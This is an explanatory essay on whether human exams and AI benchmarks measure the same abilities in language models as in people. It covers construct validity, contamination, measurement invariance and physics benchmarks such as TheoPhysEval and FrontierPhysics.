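Catastrophic failures would need a separate count and many more tasks. Even if a model made no catastrophic error in 220 independent tasks, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 73. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, an evaluator would need about 3,000 tasks with no such error, more than twice GDPval's total.

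## Whether the test measures the same ability in machines

GDPval's graders read the memo or spreadsheet that a client would have received. An exam gives less direct evidence, because clients don't hire lawyers to answer multiple-choice questions. Legal competence has to be inferred from a bar exam score, and that inference can be sound for a person but unsound for a machine with the same score.

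Psychometricians treat this as a question of construct validity, which is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of a construct. A construct is something that can't be observed directly, such as legal competence or mathematical reasoning. According to the National Academies' *Validity of the Achievement Levels* (2017), specialists now apply the idea to interpretations and uses of a score, not to the test itself. The bar exam may therefore be valid for licensing law graduates but not for judging machines.

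A very consistent test can still be invalid. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose rankings barely change when it is run again. Its questions come from a programming tutorial site, and the models trained on that site score highest. The rankings are stable because what the models memorized stays the same, but they provide little evidence of whether the models can code.

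### From exam answers to a licence

Michael Kane breaks the inference into steps and looks for evidence for each one. For an exam, the steps go from the answers to a score, then to performance on all questions of that kind, then to performance in real work, and finally to a decision. The table applies this method to the bar exam.

| Link | Evidence needed for a law graduate | Evidence needed for a model |
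|---|---|---|
| Answers to score | The answer key is correct, and trained graders agree about the essays | The same, with graders who don't know that a machine wrote the essays |
| Score to domain | The exam has enough questions and covers the subjects fairly | The questions are also new to the model, and its score survives rewording |
| Domain to real work | Graduates with higher scores turn out to be better lawyers | Models with higher scores do better legal work, according to lawyers who check it |
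| Real work to decision | Licensing people at this score does more good than harm | Using the model for a particular task does more good than harm, given who checks its work |

Inferring the graduate's ability across the domain from a test score mostly requires enough questions to limit chance variation. A model's score also varies by chance, but it can change for reasons that hardly affect people, such as how much guidance the prompt gives, which made a large difference to GPT-4's multiple-choice result.

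People and machines differ most in how well an exam score predicts real work. The bar exam doesn't test whether a lawyer can calm an anxious client, remember last week's phone call or notice that a document is missing. A licensing board can mostly ignore this, because someone who has finished law school and passed the exam usually has these skills too. A machine can have the tested skills without the untested ones. GPT-5, for example, did very well on the general knowledge in Hendrycks and colleagues' checklist but couldn't retain what it learned from one session to the next.

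Whether a passing score is enough to grant a licence depends on the consequences of mistakes. A lawyer who misunderstands a filing deadline harms a few clients and may lose their licence. A model with the same misunderstanding could repeat it to everyone who asks, so a state might reasonably demand a higher standard from the model even if the test measured the same ability in both.

### How often benchmark papers supply the evidence

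Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how AI researchers handle these questions. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. From these, 29 specialists selected and reviewed 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

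| Link | What the 445 papers did |
|---|---|
| Answers to score | 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact match |
| Score to domain | 17.1% chose at least some questions at random, and 16.0% used margins of error or statistical tests |
| Domain to real work | Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting |

Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. That figure is generous, because it includes papers that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better. The ability being tested was defined in 78.2% of the papers, but nearly half of the definitions were contested.

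The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops at 2024 and excludes benchmarks that companies published outside conferences, including many cited in today's product announcements. Still, the evidence is weakest on the link between test results and real work, which is the link most important to an expert-level claim.

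### Questions from the training data

Contamination occurs when a model has met the test questions, or close copies of them, during training. If a model has memorised the answers to a share *m* of the questions and would get a share *p* of new ones right, its expected score is:

score = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *p*

A model that can answer 60% of new questions and has memorised 30% of the test will score 72%, because it gets the memorised questions right and 60% of the rest. If the cut score is 70%, it passes only because of memorisation. Its score on new questions is easy to calculate if the memorised share is known, but outsiders rarely know that share, and developers may not know it either.

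Contamination can happen without cheating. Bean and colleagues point out that researchers who keep trying to improve on a popular benchmark will end up with methods that suit that benchmark, even if no questions leak. Their example is GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Models scored significantly lower on similar new questions written by other researchers. GPT-6 Astra's much lower score on the newer version of ExploitBench may be a recent example.

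New questions are the best protection. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 research-level calculations in theoretical physics whose answers, as far as they knew, nobody had published. Contributors often took a calculation from one of their own papers and changed it enough that the old answer was no help. One problem moves a black-hole calculation from five dimensions to four. One of the original paper's authors needed about a day to redo it, and Chandra and colleagues estimate that the few other people able to do it would have needed several days.

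GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and the ability to run code, got 49 of the 50 problems right. Without web search it got 46. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 either way. Many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers, so the models must have memorised much of the physics literature. Contamination would mean that a model had memorised the answer itself. Memorising formulas is different, because a formula for five dimensions doesn't contain the answer for four, and physicists memorise formulas too. Chandra and colleagues can't completely rule out contamination, because some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems, but it is an unlikely explanation for 49 correct answers.

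### Clues in the answer format

The options in a multiple-choice question can help a model guess the answer without knowing the subject. If it can discard six of ten options because they are badly worded or don't fit with the rest, its chance of guessing correctly rises from 10% to 25%. People do this too, and Nedelsky's method relies on it. This is a problem if a model is better at it than the people for whom the judges set the cut score, which is plausible for a system that has trained on more exam questions than any student has seen.

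The multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam have between 2 and 21 options. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, warn that models may answer them by elimination rather than by knowing the field. They didn't measure how often this happens. An evaluator could measure it by showing a model the options without the question, since any score above the guessing rate must come from clues in the options or from memory.

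The format can also make a model look worse than it is. Sharma and colleagues put 513 questions to 37 models, and their program could not extract an answer from 8.2% of the responses, mostly because the output was empty or the request had failed. One model, o1-mini, produced no usable answers. The researchers excluded it because counting its responses as errors would have given it a score of zero, which would not have measured its knowledge.

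Chandra and colleagues avoided both problems fairly well by asking for numbers that nobody could guess. But to do this they had to turn formulas into numerical answers, and two of their questions turned out to omit conventions that a solver needed.

### Parts of the job that the test leaves out

Calculations like those in TheoPhysEval come late in a physicist's project, after somebody has built a theory, found a question worth asking and turned it into a calculation. Chandra and colleagues say this, and they don't claim that their results show all-round excellence at research.

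*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tests more of the job. Forty-two physicists turned their own past projects into 56 tasks. An agent gets a brief like one a supervisor might give at the start of a project, and has up to ten hours to survey the literature, choose a method, do the work and write a paper. The agent passes only if its numerical results are correct and its work meets every requirement that the task's author considers essential.

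| Model | TheoPhysEval (calculations) | FrontierPhysics (whole projects) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92% | 27.4% |

Astra had three attempts at each task, or 168 in all. Its numbers were correct in 66 attempts, but only 39 of those also met the other requirements. The researchers also studied 143 failed attempts from a run in which Astra used slightly less computation. In 48% of these failures, Astra reasoned without enough rigour, for example by checking a result with a method that relied on the same mistaken assumption. In 34%, it showed poor physical intuition, such as failing to see which source of error mattered most in an experiment. Some attempts had several faults. Gaps in physics knowledge were not the main problem.

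These results are compatible with a score of 98% on TheoPhysEval. Human physicists who calculate accurately usually also have some skill at choosing and checking calculations, but the results show that a model that calculates accurately may lack that skill.

These results don't show that Astra is worse than a borderline expert. No physicist tried to complete somebody else's project in ten hours, and contributors reported that the original projects had taken about 270 days on average. The contributors' own papers, where available, scored 96.2% on the writing criteria, but the contributors had written many of those criteria with that work in mind. A panel might expect a competent physicist from a neighbouring field to pass only a few of the tasks, in which case Astra's 23.2% could be above the cut score.

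### When equal ability doesn't mean equal scores

A cut score set on people works for machines only if the questions relate to ability in the same way for both. Psychometricians call this property measurement invariance. Test takers with equal ability must have an equal chance of answering each question correctly, whatever group they belong to:

P(correct on question *j* | ability θ, group *g*) = P(correct on question *j* | ability θ)

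This has to hold for every question, every level of ability and every group. The groups can differ in ability. If machines were better lawyers than people, they should score higher on an invariant test. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) uses Meredith's more general version from 1993, which also covers tests without right and wrong answers.

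The pharmacists' dosage test, with 30 text questions, 10 chart questions and a cut score of 32, can illustrate what happens when invariance fails. For simplicity, this example assumes that a borderline pharmacist has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly. In the Rasch model, a pharmacist whose ability is one logit lower has a 60% chance on each question and would clearly fail, with an average score of about 24.

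Machine A has the same ability as this weaker pharmacist, meaning it does equally well on dosage problems that are new to it. But the text questions resemble published exercises, which makes each one two logits easier for the machine than for a person. Machine B is as able as a strong pharmacist who is one logit above the borderline, but each chart question is four logits harder for it than for a person.

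| Test taker | Chance on text questions | Chance on chart questions | Expected score | Result at a cut of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline pharmacist | 80% | 80% | 32.0 | On the line |
| Weaker pharmacist | 60% | 60% | 23.8 | Fail |
| Machine A, equally able | 92% | 60% | 33.4 | Pass |
| Strong pharmacist | 92% | 92% | 36.6 | Pass |
| Machine B, equally able | 92% | 17% | 29.1 | Fail |

The judges' cut score of 32 is right for people. If evaluators knew the size of the shift, they could calculate a separate cut score for Machine A. A borderline machine of this kind would have a 97% chance of answering each text question correctly and an 80% chance on each of the others, so its cut score would be 37. The next model would probably need a different cut score.

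Whether it is wrong to fail Machine B depends on the job. If the pharmacy's software supplies the chart's figures as text, the machine could do the work, and failing it is a mistake. If the pharmacist has to read charts, chart reading is part of the ability, and the machine is less able than the strong pharmacist. A statistical check can show that a question works differently for two groups, but someone who knows the work has to judge whether the difference matters.

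The clearest evidence that a test can fail to measure the same thing in machines comes from personality tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that gave three language models a standard personality questionnaire. The models tended to agree with statements even when the statements described opposite tendencies, which shifted their answers by up to 1.5 points. Their answers also didn't group into the five traits that the questionnaire measures in people, although the usual statistic for consistency could still look acceptable. These results are a good reason not to call a model extraverted, but they are weaker evidence about exams, because a dosage calculation has a right answer that a model can't reach by agreeing with everything.

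The evidence from exams is mixed. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews research on whether test developers can use models in place of students to estimate how hard questions are. Models often preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but the extent varies widely between subjects and tests. On a Brazilian national exam with 1,031 questions, ten models consistently underestimated the difficulty. A cut score based on human data could therefore be roughly right for a model on one exam and badly wrong on another, and telling which would require comparing models with humans question by question.

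### Why agreement between tests can mislead

An exam may work differently for machines than for people, so evaluators could compare models' results on several exams. Two mathematics tests should rank models similarly, which psychometricians call convergent validity. Their rankings should also match each other more closely than they match the ranking from a history quiz, which is called discriminant validity. If all three rankings match equally closely, the tests might be measuring something more general than mathematical ability.

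Language models that score well on one benchmark often score well on others, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the benchmarks measure the same ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes Ilić and Gignac's study of 591 models, in which a single general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in benchmark scores. Kearns argues that such factors are often proxies for model size. Similarly, schoolchildren with bigger feet read better because they are older, so someone who tested children of all ages might conclude that shoe size measures reading ability.

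Size can't be the whole explanation, since it accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor. But its influence still makes agreement between benchmarks weaker evidence than it looks. Kearns addresses this with a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, which produce the scores together with measurement error. This model fitted results from a large public leaderboard better than a standard factor model did. It also predicted scores on benchmarks outside the original set more accurately than a method based on scaling laws, which relate an AI model's performance to its size.

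That is progress toward linking a score to a wider domain of questions, but it can't link the score to real work, because every measurement in the data is a benchmark score. Kearns also questions whether language models form a population in the way people do. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and this year's models can be quite different from last year's.

Sharma and colleagues looked for separate abilities within Humanity's Last Exam, using 428 multiple-choice questions and the 29 models with nearly complete answers. If chemistry and history questions measured distinct abilities, the patterns of right and wrong answers should cluster by subject. Subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns, compared with an average of 3.1% in simulated data where the models differed in just one ability. This is no evidence of separate abilities,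 and the same check would usually have detected them if they correlated at 0.8 or less.

However, the models' rankings in different subjects had a typical correlation of 0.43, whereas a single ability would have produced about 0.68. Some models therefore probably do have modest strengths in particular subjects. But this part of the exam has only 22 usable chemistry questions, so its chemistry score can't support a claim that a model has expert-level chemistry as a distinct skill.

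A science test can separate chemists from physicists, as the gap on GPQA between specialists and scientists from neighbouring fields shows. When models take the same test, it may mainly separate stronger models from weaker ones. This doesn't prove that a model answers chemistry questions without using chemistry. People have to choose a field, but developers train each model on all of them, so few models know chemistry but no physics.

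The same study found that the exam measured ability most precisely around the level of the typical model in the sample, and much less precisely around the level of the two or three strongest. A question is most informative about models that have a roughly even chance of answering it correctly, and the original set included 85 questions that all 29 models missed. This matters for cut scores because a licensing board would want the greatest precision near the pass mark. No people took the questions, so nobody knows where the pass mark for an expert would be on this scale, but if it is near the top, the exam is least precise there. The exact values are uncertain because 29 models are few for this kind of analysis and the estimates changed when the researchers reran it from different starting points.

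### What an exam can tell us about a machine

Some critics would reject the whole exercise. In *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, Riemer and Peter (2026) accept that a good bar exam result helps predict whether a student will make a competent lawyer, but argue that "for AI it measures only performance on the test itself". Sühr and colleagues compare giving a human test to a language model with putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, and a reading of zero would not mean it had died.

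Riemer and Peter say that the score has no meaning beyond the test. Sühr and colleagues allow that it could mean what it means for humans, but say that nobody should assume this without evidence. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) similarly conceded that human tests could be informative where models behave enough like people, provided researchers establish this case by case.

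TheoPhysEval is hard to reconcile with the stronger objection, that good results on older physics tests reflect only those tests. If that were true, Astra should have done badly on 50 unpublished problems from 11 areas of physics, but it got only one wrong. Because this was a single run, its true success rate on such problems could be as low as about 89%, which is still very high. The problems came from people the organisers knew, and some fields produce more checkable calculations than others, so the result applies best to calculations that adapt known techniques. For those calculations, the score looks like a reliable guide to performance beyond the test.

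The study also shows that answer keys can be wrong. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then found subtle errors in the human solutions. After the experts corrected those errors, Astra's answers were right. Answer keys for other physics tests have similar faults. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had specialists regrade leading benchmarks. According to a summary by You and colleagues, many apparent failures came from grading errors, wrong reference solutions and unclear questions.

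Rechecking only the questions where a model disagrees with the answer key can raise its score but never lower it. The risk is small when the answers are long numbers, because an expert and a model will rarely arrive at the same wrong number by accident, but it is larger on multiple-choice tests. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, recommend looking for questions on which success is uncorrelated or negatively correlated with performance on the rest of the test. A wrong key can cause this pattern, and anyone could look for it if developers published their models' answers to each question.

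The best evidence that an AI system can do real work is that it has already done such work. Chandra and colleagues point to mathematics, where AI agents have solved important open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI released that solution with a formal proof in September 2026. These solutions show that a system can produce new mathematics of this kind, without any need to infer it from a test. They are also what one would expect if Astra's near-perfect score on FrontierMath Tier 4 reflected a real mathematical ability.

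A few successes don't give a success rate, however, because people hear much less about the problems that AI tried and failed to solve than about those it solved. Adamczewski and Bloom's test of open conjectures is useful partly because it counts the failures. Success in mathematics is also weak evidence about other professions. Even in theoretical physics, which is closely related to mathematics, Chandra and colleagues say that autonomous agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough. In their experience, agents are poor at judging which problems are interesting and at switching to an easier problem when they get stuck, though they say they haven't measured this.

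Much of the disagreement arises because people want to draw different conclusions from test scores. Claiming that a model has a physicist's understanding requires evidence that its answers come from the same kind of ability, which high scores alone can't provide. A physicist who wants an integral done correctly needs to know only how often the model gets such integrals right. Measurement invariance matters to that physicist only when he or she relies on a human cut score, or on the mix of skills humans usually have, to infer something that nobody has tested in the model.

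Supervisors used to give new researchers problems like the 50 in this test so that they could learn the techniques and obtain an original result. Chandra and colleagues now consider this inappropriate unless everyone understands that the purpose is only to practise. The evidence supports that decision well, because the test problems are the same kind of work that the students would have done. A department that replaced a postdoctoral researcher with Astra would be relying on skills that these problems didn't test, and the same model failed most of its attempts at FrontierPhysics, which requires those skills.
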